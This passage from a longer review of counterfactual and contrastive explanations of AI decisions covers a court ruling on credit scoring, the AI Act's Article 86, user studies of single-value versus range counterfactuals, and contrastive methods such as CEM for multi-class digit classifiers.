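| Debt of 20 | −1.00 | Refused |
| Debt of 12 | −0.20 | Refused |
| Debt of 10 | 0 | Approved |

A search for the nearest approval would return only one of the two approvals, and which one depends on how the features are scaled. The whole table shows the direction of each feature's effect and that a unit of debt counts twice as much as a unit of income. A list of variations could also include data that made no difference. If CK suspected that her address had lowered her score, D&B could tell her what a different address would have done. A counterfactual that leaves the address unchanged is no evidence of whether it lowered her score.

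It isn't clear what the Court meant by a "different result". If the result is the contract, only variations that lead to approval count. But elsewhere the judgment gives a credit profile as an example of a result, and on that reading a score that rises from −0.50 to −0.25 is already a different result. A change in score would also be easier for a credit agency to report. An agency that doesn't know its client's approval threshold can calculate how a higher income would affect the score, but it can't find the smallest change that would lead to approval.

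The sentence also doesn't specify how many variations a company must describe, how large they should be, or whether the company should change several features together. A company that chose the variations freely could report only the ones that suited it.

### Do counterfactuals satisfy the Court?

One argument that counterfactual explanations satisfy the judgment is that "with an income of 50, you would have been approved" describes a variation that would have led to a different result. The statement is also short, and the applicant needs no technical knowledge to understand it. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), supports this argument more strongly than the judgment does, because it describes information about variations as something that "could in particular be appropriate". But the press release is not binding, and the judgment only allows the Vienna court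 to find such information sufficient.

The ruling arguably demands more than a counterfactual, because CK must be able to understand which of her data D&B used and, according to the press release, "how they have been used". A counterfactual about income doesn't reveal that the lender also considered debt. The word "principles" also suggests something that applies to more than one person. The toy lender refuses everyone who earns less than 20, which is arguably one of its principles, but no applicant would learn this from her own counterfactual.

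The Advocate General's Opinion supports this more demanding interpretation, but less strongly than it first appears. He wanted the explanation to describe the method, the criteria and their weighting, and to let CK verify an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between them and the result. The judges had his Opinion but included neither the weighting nor this test in their answer. They noted that a different part of the same article lets CK check whether her personal data are correct.

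*Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026), which cites the judgment, argues that automatically generated explanations, including counterfactuals, don't by themselves satisfy the right to contest a decision, and that companies shouldn't treat them as enough to comply with the GDPR. This is plausible in CK's case. A counterfactual might show her that a different address would have raised her score, but she would need other evidence to argue that her address is a poor guide to whether she will pay €10 a month.

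*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) is about what people wrongly infer from a counterfactual. A refused applicant may assume that the advice will still be valid if she takes two years to follow it. With a complex model, that can be false even if nobody retrains it, because her age has changed along with the feature she was working on. A company could warn her by including the effect of age among the variations it reports.

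On balance, the text of the judgment supports the more demanding interpretation. A set of variations covering all the data that mattered would probably meet the Court's standard, but a single counterfactual showing the smallest change that would have led to approval might not. The Vienna court still has some freedom to accept such an explanation.

### Trade secrets and other people's data

An Austrian law generally excluded access to information if disclosure would compromise a company's business or trade secrets. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not permit such a general exclusion, because it requires the interests to be weighed in each case. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The same procedure applies to data about third parties, which the expert's list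 of scores could have contained.

The Advocate General expected few conflicts over trade secrets, since applicants have no right to the algorithm itself. He also suggested that anonymized examples of similar cases could help a person understand her own case. Such examples would reintroduce the comparison with other applicants that American lenders use to identify the principal reasons for an adverse decision.

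Telling applicants how variations in their data would have changed the result could create more conflicts than he expected. Detailed answers to many applicants, like a long list of counterfactuals, may gradually reveal the model that a credit agency wants to protect.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

If a loan officer uses a score to help make a decision, the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions may not apply. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. It covers decisions that a company or public body takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other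 EU law doesn't already provide it. According to Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) suggests that Article 86 may make explanations of individual decisions more important. Its example is a loan that the lender would have approved had the amount been $16,000 lower. Such a counterfactual could help explain a main element of the decision, but it leaves out the system's role, for instance whether the loan officer could have overruled the score.

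The date from which people can use this right is now uncertain. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026. In July 2026, however, the European Union amended the AI Act to postpone the rules on classifying high-risk systems, the requirements for those systems, and the duties of the companies that provide and use them. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that control access to essential services, including credit scoring, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Article 86 was not postponed, and the amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general application date.

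Read literally, Article 86 already applies. But it gives rights only when a decision relies on a high-risk system, and the provision that makes a system high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A lender could argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk until then. An applicant could reply that the legislators chose which provisions to postpone and did not postpone Article 86.

Under another amended provision, the act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed rules take effect only if their design changes significantly after that date, though systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A bank that keeps using an old scoring system could therefore remain outside Article 86 indefinitely. The GDPR's duty to explain solely automated decisions has no such exception for older systems.

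## What people learn from counterfactuals: single values and ranges

The Court of Justice wants explanations that people can understand, but only experiments can show whether counterfactuals help anyone understand a decision. Such experiments are rare. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanation, of which only 21 per cent included any user testing.

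A refused applicant who reads "with an income of 50, you would have been approved" might learn how the lender decides, or only one way to change one decision. Researchers can test this by asking her to predict the lender's decisions on other applications. They can also ask how satisfied she is or how well she thinks she understands the lender, but high ratings don't mean her predictions are accurate.

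### Over or under the limit

Warren and colleagues asked 127 people to test SafeLimit, an imaginary app that calculates whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app applied a standard formula to five features: units of alcohol, body weight, duration of drinking, gender, and whether the person had a full stomach. Participants first judged 40 cases and saw the app's result after each answer. Some also read a counterfactual, for instance that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. Others read a causal explanation, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units". A control group read only that John was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without seeing results or explanations.

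The table shows each group's accuracy over both rounds and its average ratings. The ratings are totals for eight statements, each scored from 1 to 5.

| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group was significantly more accurate than the control group, but by fewer than four correct answers out of 80. It was also more accurate than the causal group, though not significantly. Its satisfaction and trust ratings were well above the causal group's, and both differences were significant. People therefore clearly preferred counterfactuals to causal explanations, but the study doesn't clearly show that they learned more from them.

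The causal and counterfactual explanations differed in content as well as wording. "Because he drank 4 units" repeats a number participants could already see, while the counterfactual adds a number that would have changed the verdict. Warren and colleagues suggest this may be why people disliked the causal explanations. A causal explanation that gave the app's general rule might have done better.

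Participants predicted more accurately when asked to consider a categorical feature (gender or stomach fullness) than a continuous one (units, weight or duration). Their accuracy also improved between the two rounds for categorical features, but not for continuous ones. This happened whether or not they had read explanations, so the improvement probably came from practice. The researchers suspect that the number of possible values matters more than the type of feature. Their cases included 60 different durations and 36 different weights, but only two values each for gender and stomach fullness.

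Warren, Byrne and Keane studied the two types of feature again in *Categorical and continuous features in counterfactual explanations of AI systems* (2023) and in an extended paper in December 2024. A doctoral thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), reports three experiments with 127, 136 and 211 participants. It concludes that counterfactuals improve understanding slightly more than causal explanations do, that users prefer counterfactuals, and that categorical features are easier to understand than continuous ones.

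### From one value to a range

If a feature has only two values, a single counterfactual covers the only alternative. For example, someone who learns that John would have been under the limit on a full stomach knows the outcome for both a full and an empty stomach. A counterfactual with an income of 50, however, covers only one of many possible incomes.

The toy lender's applicant, who earns 40 and owes 15, would learn more from the range "any income of 50 or more" than from a single value. With the range, she would know that an income of 70 would also be enough, but with the single value she could only guess. The range is closer to a general reason because it covers many possible applications instead of one.

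The income range still depends on her debt. Someone who earns 60 and owes 25 scores −0.5, so the lender refuses him although his income is in the range. A statement that is true of everyone also needs a range for debt: the lender approves all applicants who earn at least 50 and owe no more than 15. The toy lender uses only two features, so two ranges are enough. A lender with ten features might need ten ranges, and few other applicants would fall within all of them.

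Even a complete set of ranges describes only one way to be approved. An applicant who earns 40 and owes 10 is outside the income range but still gets the loan. A category-level reason for refusal, such as an income below 20, has no such exceptions.

### Guessing house prices

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested whether people benefit from ranges. They recruited 236 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to estimate the prices of Dutch houses. Each house had ten features, including its living area, year of construction and number of bathrooms. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, also estimated the prices, and participants knew it only as "the AI".

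The model predicted a price rather than a class, so it had no decision boundary to cross. The researchers created one by looking for changes that would lower the predicted price by 50,000. They randomly assigned participants to receive no explanation, SHAP values, counterfactuals with single values, or counterfactuals with intervals. To find the intervals, a program searched for a set of ranges, one per feature, that together met the target. Each range covered a tenth of its feature's scale. For example, a single-value explanation might give a living area of 90 square metres, and an interval explanation might give 85 to 95.

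Every participant completed three tasks in the same order. For the first 20 houses, they saw the AI's prediction, with an explanation if there was one, and estimated the true price. For the next 20, they saw only the features and estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction. They then saw the answers and any explanation. For the last 30, they chose whether to let the AI estimate the price or estimate it themselves. Better estimates in this last task improved their chance of winning a £50 gift card.

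In the first task, the interval group's errors were smaller than the control group's by 0.164 standard deviations on a transformed scale, a small but statistically significant difference. The reductions for single values (0.123) and SHAP values (0.097) were not significant. Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the three types of explanation, though they write that their results clearly show the superiority of intervals. The estimated advantage of intervals over single values is only 0.041, which could easily be chance.

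Participants could see the AI's prediction, so they might have made smaller errors just by moving their own estimates closer to it, without understanding the AI any better. In the last task, people made larger errors when they relied on their own judgment than when they followed the AI, so copying it would often have helped.

The second task is a better test of whether people learned how the AI worked, because they had to predict its output without help. None of the groups differed significantly from each other in predicting the AI's output or in estimating the true price. By then participants had seen 20 houses with explanations, and they still received an explanation after each answer.

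The clearest effect was on trust, which Röber and colleagues measured by people's choices in the third task rather than by a questionnaire. When all ten features were visible, the interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the control group. The estimated coefficient was 3.989 in log-odds, so if two people otherwise had the same tendency to rely on the AI, the odds of choosing it would be about 54 times as high for the one in the interval group. This doesn't mean that the interval group chose the AI 54 times as often. The other two groups did not differ significantly from the control group, and neither did the interval group when the researchers hid three features.

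Relying on the AI was often sensible in this experiment. But the researchers didn't vary the AI's accuracy, so they couldn't test whether intervals help people recognize its mistakes. More trust without better predictions could be dangerous if the AI were less reliable. In the husky experiment, by contrast, explanations were useful because they made people trust a bad classifier less.

Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that showed this danger. Users of a simulated app for insulin doses reported a better understanding of it after reading contrastive rules, but they were no better than the control group at predicting its advice. They also tended to follow the advice even when it was wrong.

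### Reading a range and remembering a rule

Another experiment found a much larger benefit. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, showed 252 people explanations of refused loan applications. The classifier used the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, and the amount and term of the loan. Half the participants saw single values, such as an applicant income of $854, and half saw ranges, such as $412 to $1,013. The program that found the ranges guaranteed that the classifier would approve any application within all of them.

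Participants answered 12 questions. They had to identify the change most likely to get an application approved, predict the decision on an altered application, and work out which feature of an approved application would be most likely to lead to rejection if it changed. The table gives the average scores.

| Measure | Maximum | Single values | Ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 12 | 5.46 | 9.24 |
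| Self-reported understanding | 25 | 13.49 | 18.33 |
| Confident predictions | 4 | 1.31 | 2.17 |

Group membership accounted for almost half of the variation in correct answers that the researchers' other factors did not explain. The explanation's format (table, sentences or number lines) made no clear difference to the number of correct answers, but people finished about two minutes faster with number lines than with sentences.

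The participants' comments help to explain the result. Of the 127 people who saw ranges, 59 described checking whether an application's values fell within them. Of the 125 who saw single values, 45 described judging how close an application was to those values, which is unreliable. The toy lender refuses an application with an income of 49 and a debt of 15, which is very close to the counterfactual income of 50, but approves one with an income of 80, which is much further away. Some people who saw ranges assumed that each range an application met made approval more likely. VanNostrand and colleagues agree, but only meeting all the ranges guarantees approval.

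These participants could look at the explanation while they answered, unlike those who had to predict house prices from the features alone. A person can check whether $900 lies between $412 and $1,013 without having learned anything about the classifier's other decisions. The large advantage for ranges therefore shows that people can apply them to variations of one application, but not that they could explain or predict the refusal of a different applicant. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much either type helped.

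This limited ability may be enough for someone planning to reapply. She can keep the explanation and check her new figures against it, as long as the lender doesn't change its model.

VanNostrand and colleagues found that people who reported better understanding, or made more confident predictions, tended to answer more questions correctly. Together, the two measures accounted for 24 per cent of the variation in correct answers. Some of this connection may arise because ranges increased reported understanding, confidence and the number of correct answers.

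Knowing what to change also didn't always make the decision seem reasonable. In their comments, 69 of the 252 participants were confused about why the explanation gave particular values. For example, some explanations recommended borrowing more, which seemed illogical to people who expected smaller loans to be easier to get.

Giving people control over the search may not help them learn more either. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) let 64 non-experts generate as many counterfactuals as they liked for a yes-or-no classifier. The search settings stayed fixed for one group and varied at random for another, while the third group could choose which features to exclude and how much weight to give each feature. The groups did not differ in measured understanding or satisfaction. The group with fixed settings reported the best understanding,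 and the group that controlled the settings reported the most mental effort and frustration. With only about 21 people per group, the experiment could have been too small to detect modest differences in learning.

### Distance, simplicity and what people like

Most researchers compare counterfactual methods by calculating metrics, such as the number of features changed or the distance from the original input, rather than by asking people. Many searches minimize these same quantities. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) examined whether such metrics predict people's opinions in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* They selected a varied sample of 85 counterfactuals from nearly a thousand generated for classifiers of mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease. They asked 167 people to rate these for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction,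 with about 24 people rating each one.

All five measures, including understandability, are ratings, and participants didn't have to predict what a classifier would do. The ratings were so closely related that the researchers also averaged them into one quality score.

Only one of the seven metrics they calculated, the trust score, correlated significantly with the quality score across all 85 counterfactuals. The trust score compares a counterfactual's distance from known examples of its new class with its distance from examples of other classes. Despite its name, it doesn't measure anyone's trust. Its correlation with the quality score was 0.307, which accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation. The other six metrics, including distance and the number of changes, all had correlations between -0.1 and 0.1.

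The results differed between subjects, which the overall figures don't show. For mushrooms, several metrics, including distance and the number of changes, correlated negatively with ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). For obesity, the significant correlations were mostly positive, and for heart disease there were none. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred small changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive ones for obesity. That conclusion holds only if they reversed the rating scale before the analysis, since it ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no". If they didn't, the preferences are the other way round. In either case, a metric that suits one subject may not suit another.

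Combining the metrics didn't help much. The researchers tried all 127 possible combinations with several types of statistical model. The best combination predicted 33 per cent of the variation in satisfaction with the heart disease counterfactuals, the example they show in detail, and most did far worse. Each subject had only 25 or 30 counterfactuals, enough to detect a correlation of 0.5 reliably but not a weaker one. So it is unlikely that any of these metrics can replace asking people, but the study doesn't show that they are all irrelevant.

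A metric designed around users may do better. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports that its model predicted which counterfactual a user would prefer with 84 per cent accuracy. The study also included interviews with 43 people about how they chose.

Preferences can also depend on the situation. Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, asked 17 people about explanations of automated home devices. The participants preferred causal explanations when they were short of time and counterfactuals when they wanted to fix a problem. Neither study shows that people learn more from the explanations they prefer.

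### Forty explanations or one

SafeLimit's users read 40 explanations before they judged the new cases, but a refused applicant usually gets only one. If 40 counterfactuals improve people's predictions by less than five percentage points, a single one is unlikely to reveal a lender's rule. But a real applicant knows her own finances and has a stronger reason to read the explanation carefully. VanNostrand's participants only imagined being refused and were paid $4 plus a bonus of up to $2, so their results can't show how people behave when they need the money.

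The experiments that measured understanding also used few features, all with familiar names. People can check four ranges one at a time, but 56 ranges for one of Equifax's networks would be much harder to use, and a range for every pixel of a photograph would mean nothing to most readers.

Most of the tasks had only two outcomes, so a change that prevented one led to the other. The obesity classifier had seven classes, so a counterfactual that changed the prediction from one class to another did not explain the other five.

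## Ten possible answers: contrastive explanations of handwritten digits

Handwritten digits are a simple way to see what changes when a classifier has more than two classes. Many researchers use MNIST, a public collection of small greyscale pictures of the digits 0 to 9. With K classes, each prediction has K − 1 foils, so a digit classifier has nine. The classifier cannot output "not a 3", and explaining why a picture belongs to the group of all digits except 3 is a separate problem. A change that turns a 3 into a 5 may not help turn it into a 7.

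### Strokes that are there and strokes that are missing

*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM), which gives two kinds of reason for a prediction. A pertinent positive is a minimal part of the input that is enough by itself to get the same class. A pertinent negative is a minimal addition that would change the class, so its absence helps explain the prediction.

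The terms come from fields such as medicine. A patient with a cough, cold and fever could have either flu or pneumonia, but most likely has flu if there is no sputum or chills. The missing symptoms are the pertinent negatives.

In MNIST, the digits are light strokes on a black background, so a pertinent negative is a stroke that isn't there. For one picture of a 3, CEM found that adding a small horizontal line at the top makes the network classify it as a 5. The absence of that line explains why the network classifies the original as a 3 and not a 5. The original strokes can't explain the contrast, because the altered picture keeps all of them.

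Methods that highlight parts of the picture tend to miss such a reason. Neither LIME nor layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) identified the missing line. LIME, which works on patches, marked most of the pixels that form the digits. LRP, which passes a class's score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels, treated the black background as neutral.

To find a pertinent negative, the program looks for the added ink δ that solves

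min over δ: c × loss(δ) + β × Σ|δₖ| + Σδₖ² + γ × ‖(x + δ) − AE(x + δ)‖²

loss(δ) = max{score of the original digit − highest score of any other digit, −κ}

Here x is the original picture, and the scores are the network's outputs for x + δ. Suppose the network initially gives the digit 3 a score of 8 and its closest rival, the digit 5, a score of 6. The loss starts at 2 and shrinks as added ink closes the gap. With κ = 0, it stops falling once the two scores are equal. With a larger κ, it keeps falling until the 5 leads by κ.

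The next two terms keep the addition small. The sum of absolute values pushes most of the changes to exactly zero, so the addition is a stroke or two rather than a faint grey haze. The sum of squares discourages large changes to single pixels.

The last term uses a second network, an autoencoder (AE), which compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on digits should rebuild digit-like pictures well and others badly, so its error penalizes additions that don't look like something a person would write. The program tries nine values of c, raising c tenfold after a failure, and keeps the smallest addition that worked.

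The search for a pertinent positive is similar, except that δ is now ink taken from the original and placed alone on a black background. Its loss is

loss(δ) = max{highest score of any other digit − score of the original digit, −κ}

Both searches follow the slope of the network's scores, so CEM needs the same access to the network as Wachter's search, even though Dhurandhar and colleagues call the network a black box.

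The network in the digit experiment was 99.4 per cent accurate. CEM found a horizontal line that turns a 4 into a 9, a loop that turns a 1 into a 6, and additions that turn a 7 into a 9 and a 0 into an 8. For one 2, the pertinent positive was a small part of the tail. A fragment that seems too small to identify a digit can be enough because the network assigns every input to one of ten digits, so the fragment only has to score higher as a 2 than as any other digit.

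With the autoencoder, the same 2 kept a thicker tail and much of its curve. The 0 that became an 8 got extra ink in its lower loop, which made the two holes similar in size. These explanations are easier to read, but some of the ink is there because it matches how people write digits, not because it was needed to change the network's answer.

Pertinent positives are also local reasons, as Dhurandhar and colleagues accept. The strokes of a 3 may be enough for "3" on an empty background, but they can't be enough in every picture that contains them, because an 8 contains roughly the same strokes.

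The researchers fed the results back to the networks and found that every pertinent positive kept the class and every pertinent negative changed it. The program selects its answers by nearly the same test, so this is weak evidence. Better evidence comes from a second experiment, in which a network sorted a company's invoices into low, medium and high risk. Experts reviewed the explanations of 45 invoices and accepted 90.3 per cent of CEM's pertinent positives and 94.7 per cent of its pertinent negatives. They accepted 88.2 per cent of the features LRP marked as positive and 86.6 per cent of those LIME marked. CEM's lead over LRP is about one invoice. LRP and LIME offered nothing comparable to a pertinent negative.

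### Choosing the foil

CEM's loss compares the original digit with whichever other digit has the highest score. The search is therefore untargeted, and the user cannot choose the foil. Someone who asks why the network read a 4 rather than a 1 is still shown the line that would turn the 4 into a 9.

To answer the question about the 1, the program would need a different loss. For a chosen foil q, it could be

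loss(δ) = max{highest score of any digit except q − score of q, −κ}

Comparing the score for q only with the original digit's score would not ensure that the network chooses q. If q is 1 and an altered 4 scores 5.0 for "4", 5.5 for "1" and 6.0 for "9", then "1" scores higher than "4", but the network classifies the image as "9".

Even with this loss, CEM couldn't explain every contrast between two digits, because its pertinent negatives can only add ink. Turning an 8 into a 3 requires erasing the strokes on the left, and turning a 4 into a 1 also requires erasing. The pertinent positive must make the classifier score the original digit above all nine others at once, so it doesn't show which strokes rule out which digit.

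Targeted and untargeted searches are closely related. If both allow the same changes, measure distance in the same way and always find the best answer, then

untargeted distance = the smallest of the K − 1 targeted distances

The untargeted answer is therefore the closest of the nine targeted results. If we run only the untargeted search, all we learn about the other eight foils is that they are at least as far away.

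The drawback is the number of searches. Höllig, Thoma and Kulbach (2022), in *Evolutionary Counterfactual Visual Explanation*, run all nine in parallel for an MNIST digit. Each search uses a genetic algorithm, as LORE does, and needs only the classifier's output probabilities. It favours pictures that are close to the original, differ from it in few pixels and are given a high probability of being the target digit. Nine searches are manageable, but a classifier with a thousand classes would need 999 for one photograph, and few people would read all the results.

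An untargeted search gives one short answer, which is reasonable if the questioner has no foil in mind. Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues defend this choice for text in *Let the CAT out of the bag* (2021). Their method, CAT, changes a few words of a text until a classifier assigns it a different class, whereas two earlier methods, GYC and MICE, require the user to name the new class.

In one example, a classifier that sorts news into world, sports, business, and science and technology put the headline "Movie Studios to sue illegal film file traders" under science and technology. When CAT replaced "file" with "tax", the label changed to business. This shows which word mattered for that contrast, but not why the headline wasn't labeled world news.

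CAT also lists the topics that the change added (here, entertainment and politics) or removed (cryptography). In two user studies with 75 participants in total, people found it easier to predict the classifier's answers with CAT's explanations than with those of GYC or MICE. The topics may account for much of this difference, so the studies don't show whether people are better off choosing the foil themselves.

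The choice of foil sometimes affects whom an explanation helps. One invoice in the CEM experiment was medium risk, so the foil could be either low or high risk. The vendor was registered with the company, but the goods were of a risky type. CEM found that high risk was nearer, and its pertinent negative was that the vendor was not on a government list of forbidden parties. That may be useful to an auditor who fears fraud, but it doesn't help a vendor who wants faster payment and would ask why the invoice wasn't low risk.

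A compromise is to contrast the answer with only the most likely alternatives. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, expect people to ask why a classifier answered "apple pie" rather than "bread pudding", but not why it didn't answer "Greek salad". The second most likely class is a sensible guess at the foil, though the smallest change to the input that alters the answer might lead to a different class.

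### Why the winning score isn't enough

A heatmap, which colours the parts of a picture by how much they matter, can also provide a contrastive explanation, but only if it accounts for the foil's score. Suppose a toy classifier scores three digits on three features of a drawing. It adds up each digit's points and outputs the digit with the highest total. The last two columns show how far each feature favours the 4 over each foil.

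| Feature | Points for 4 | Points for 9 | Points for 1 | 4 minus 9 | 4 minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand stem | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Left stroke and crossbar | 2.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Gap at the top | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 7.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

The stem contributes more than anything else to the winning score, so an ordinary explanation of "4" would put it first. But it gives even more points to the 9 and the 1, and without it the 4 would win by more. The gap at the top is the main reason the answer is "4" and not "9". The left stroke and crossbar are the main reason it isn't "1". A contrastive weight therefore has to be the difference

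weight of a feature for t rather than q = its contribution to t's score − its contribution to q's score

Wang and Wang give another argument for using differences. Adding 5 points to the stem's contribution to each of the three digits raises the totals to 12.0, 9.5 and 7.5, but doesn't change the classifier's answer or probabilities. The stem's weight for "4" still rises from 3.0 to 8.0, while every difference in the table stays the same.

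This problem also occurs in real networks. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018), Gu, Yang and Tresp tested LRP on a photograph of a zebra and an elephant. The LRP heatmaps for the two classes were almost the same, and both showed both animals. Their contrastive version, which compares the class being explained with the other classes, marked only the zebra when explaining "zebra". They warn that contrastive heatmaps always separate the classes but don't always make sense to a person.

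With many classes, a method can subtract the foils in several ways. It can use the average of all the other classes, use only the strongest one, or weight each by how likely the classifier thinks it is. Wang and Wang prefer the last of these:

weighted contrast = contribution to t − Σ αₛ × contribution to s

αₛ = exp(score of s) / Σ exp(score of k), summed over every class k except t

In the toy example, α is 0.88 for the 9 and 0.12 for the 1. The weighted contrast is −0.56 for the stem, 0.92 for the left stroke and crossbar, and 2.38 for the gap. Subtracting the plain average instead gives −0.75, 2.25 and 2.00. This makes the left stroke and crossbar the main reason, which is true only for the contrast with the 1, an unlikely alternative.

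Wang and Wang prove that for methods based on slopes, the weighted contrast is equivalent to explaining the class's probability instead of its raw score. A classifier of this kind turns scores into probabilities by comparing them with one another, so the slope of a probability already depends on the other classes' scores. A programmer can therefore get a contrastive heatmap by running an existing method on the probability. Popular software often uses the raw score, and Wang and Wang complain that researchers rarely say which one they explained.

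In one of their examples, a network gave a photograph of a black-footed albatross a probability of 0.221 for the albatross and 0.731 for the northern fulmar. Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, highlighted the bird for both classes. Blurring everything that Grad-CAM counted against "albatross" should have raised that class's probability, but it fell below 0.05. When the researchers used the weighted version instead, it rose to 0.835.

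They repeated the test with pictures of birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars, using only cases with a serious second candidate. For the birds, the second candidate initially had an average of 0.290 of the top two classes' combined probability. When they kept only the parts of the picture that supported the second candidate, its average share rose to 0.406 with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 0.776 with the weighted version.

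A 2025 reproducibility review of *Why Not Other Classes?* objects that all these results use the class probability to judge the methods. A method that follows the probability is almost certain to beat one that follows the raw score on that measure. This weakens the experiments, but the table and the extra 5 points show that the case for differences doesn't depend on them. The review also notes that Wang and Wang didn't compare their method with other contrastive methods on a large scale, though it accepts their defence that many of those methods are meant for a different problem, finding how to change the input.

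The weighted contrast combines all the foils, so it can still give the wrong answer about a particular one. The gap has the largest weighted contrast, but the last column of the table shows that the left stroke and crossbar matter more for "why 4 and not 1?". Other methods let the user name the foil. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) produces heatmaps for "Why P, rather than Q?" without altering the picture. *DiffCAM* (2025) compares a picture with a reference group of real examples, which can be all the other classes, one class, or other members of the picture's own class.

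A pertinent negative shows what the picture would have to look like to be classified as another digit, which none of these heatmaps does. A heatmap may colour the top of a 4, but the reader has to work out that a line there would make it a 9.

### When the classes have an order

A drawing of a 4 is not halfway between drawings of a 3 and a 5, even though the number 4 comes between 3 and 5. Some other sets of classes have an order that matters to the classifier, and these behave more like credit decisions.

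Suppose the toy lender, whose score is 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debt − 1.0, offers an expensive loan for scores from 0 up to 0.5 and a cheap one for scores of 0.5 or more. The applicant who earns 40 and owes 15 needs an income of 50 for the expensive loan and 60 for the cheap one. Although there are now three outcomes, the same advice helps with both loans, and reaching the expensive one takes the applicant halfway to the cheap one. With handwritten digits, adding the line that turns a 4 into a 9 does not bring the drawing any closer to a 1.

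If one score determines the class, K ordered classes have only K − 1 thresholds, and each threshold gives a yes-or-no decision about whether the score reaches it. Ten unordered classes form 45 pairs, and each pair can have its own boundary.

In *GradCFA*, Sanderson, Mao and Woo (2025) measured how far inputs have to move between ordered classes. Their method searches for several counterfactuals at once, as DiCE does, and also favours those that change few features and resemble real data. They tested it on a network that assigns people to one of seven weight classes, always with normal weight as the target. In the table, distance is the average change per feature, scaled by the median absolute deviation. Implausibility runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a counterfactual is from its nearest real examples.

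| Original class | Steps from normal weight | Distance | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underweight | 1 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Overweight, level 1 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Overweight, level 2 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Obesity, level 1 | 3 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Obesity, level 2 | 4 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Obesity, level 3 | 5 | 0.35 | 0.67 |

The distance never falls as the number of steps grows. The search doesn't use the order of the classes, so the pattern probably comes from the network and the data. In a second test, on fetal health, the distance to "normal" was 0.34 from "suspect" and 0.36 from "pathological", which fits the pattern but is only one comparison.

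These distances measure the changes the program found, which may be much larger than a person needs. One 19-year-old was 1.75 metres tall, weighed 100 kilograms and was classed as overweight. All five counterfactuals had the person losing at least 37 kilograms, growing shorter and exercising less. Body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, falls below the usual limit of 25 after a loss of about 24 kilograms. Sanderson and colleagues suggest that a large enough weight loss outweighs the reduced exercise in the network's classification. These counterfactuals are absurd as advice, but users can make the search fix features such as height or let them change in only one direction.

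GradCFA's developers also believe that it is the first counterfactual algorithm for more than two classes, but their survey of earlier work lists two others, and CEM handled ten digits in 2018.

An order also makes it possible to say that a counterfactual has partly succeeded. *Desirability Rating-Based Counterfactual (DeRaC) Framework for Complex Multi-Output Classification Problems* (2026) starts from a set of classes that the user would accept and rates every other class by its distance from that set:

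desirability = 1 − (steps to the nearest acceptable class / steps from the lowest class to the highest)^p

With p = 1 and normal weight as the goal, level 2 obesity has a rating of 1 − 4/6, or 0.33, and level 1 overweight has a rating of 0.83. A change from level 2 obesity to level 1 overweight is "partially valid" because it raises the rating without reaching 1. For unordered classes, the rating is 1 if the class is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. If the user asked for a 1, changing a 4 into a 9 leaves the rating at 0. For a classifier that gives several outputs at once, the overall rating is a weighted average of the outputs' ratings.

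The paper tests five search methods on six datasets, most with several classes or outputs. The best method found a valid or partially valid counterfactual in almost 70 per cent of cases. The experimenters generated the desired outcomes at random, so some may have been impossible to reach, and others were goals nobody would have. In one example, a student could reach the target by failing three classes instead of none. No users took part, so it remains unknown whether people find partially valid counterfactuals helpful.

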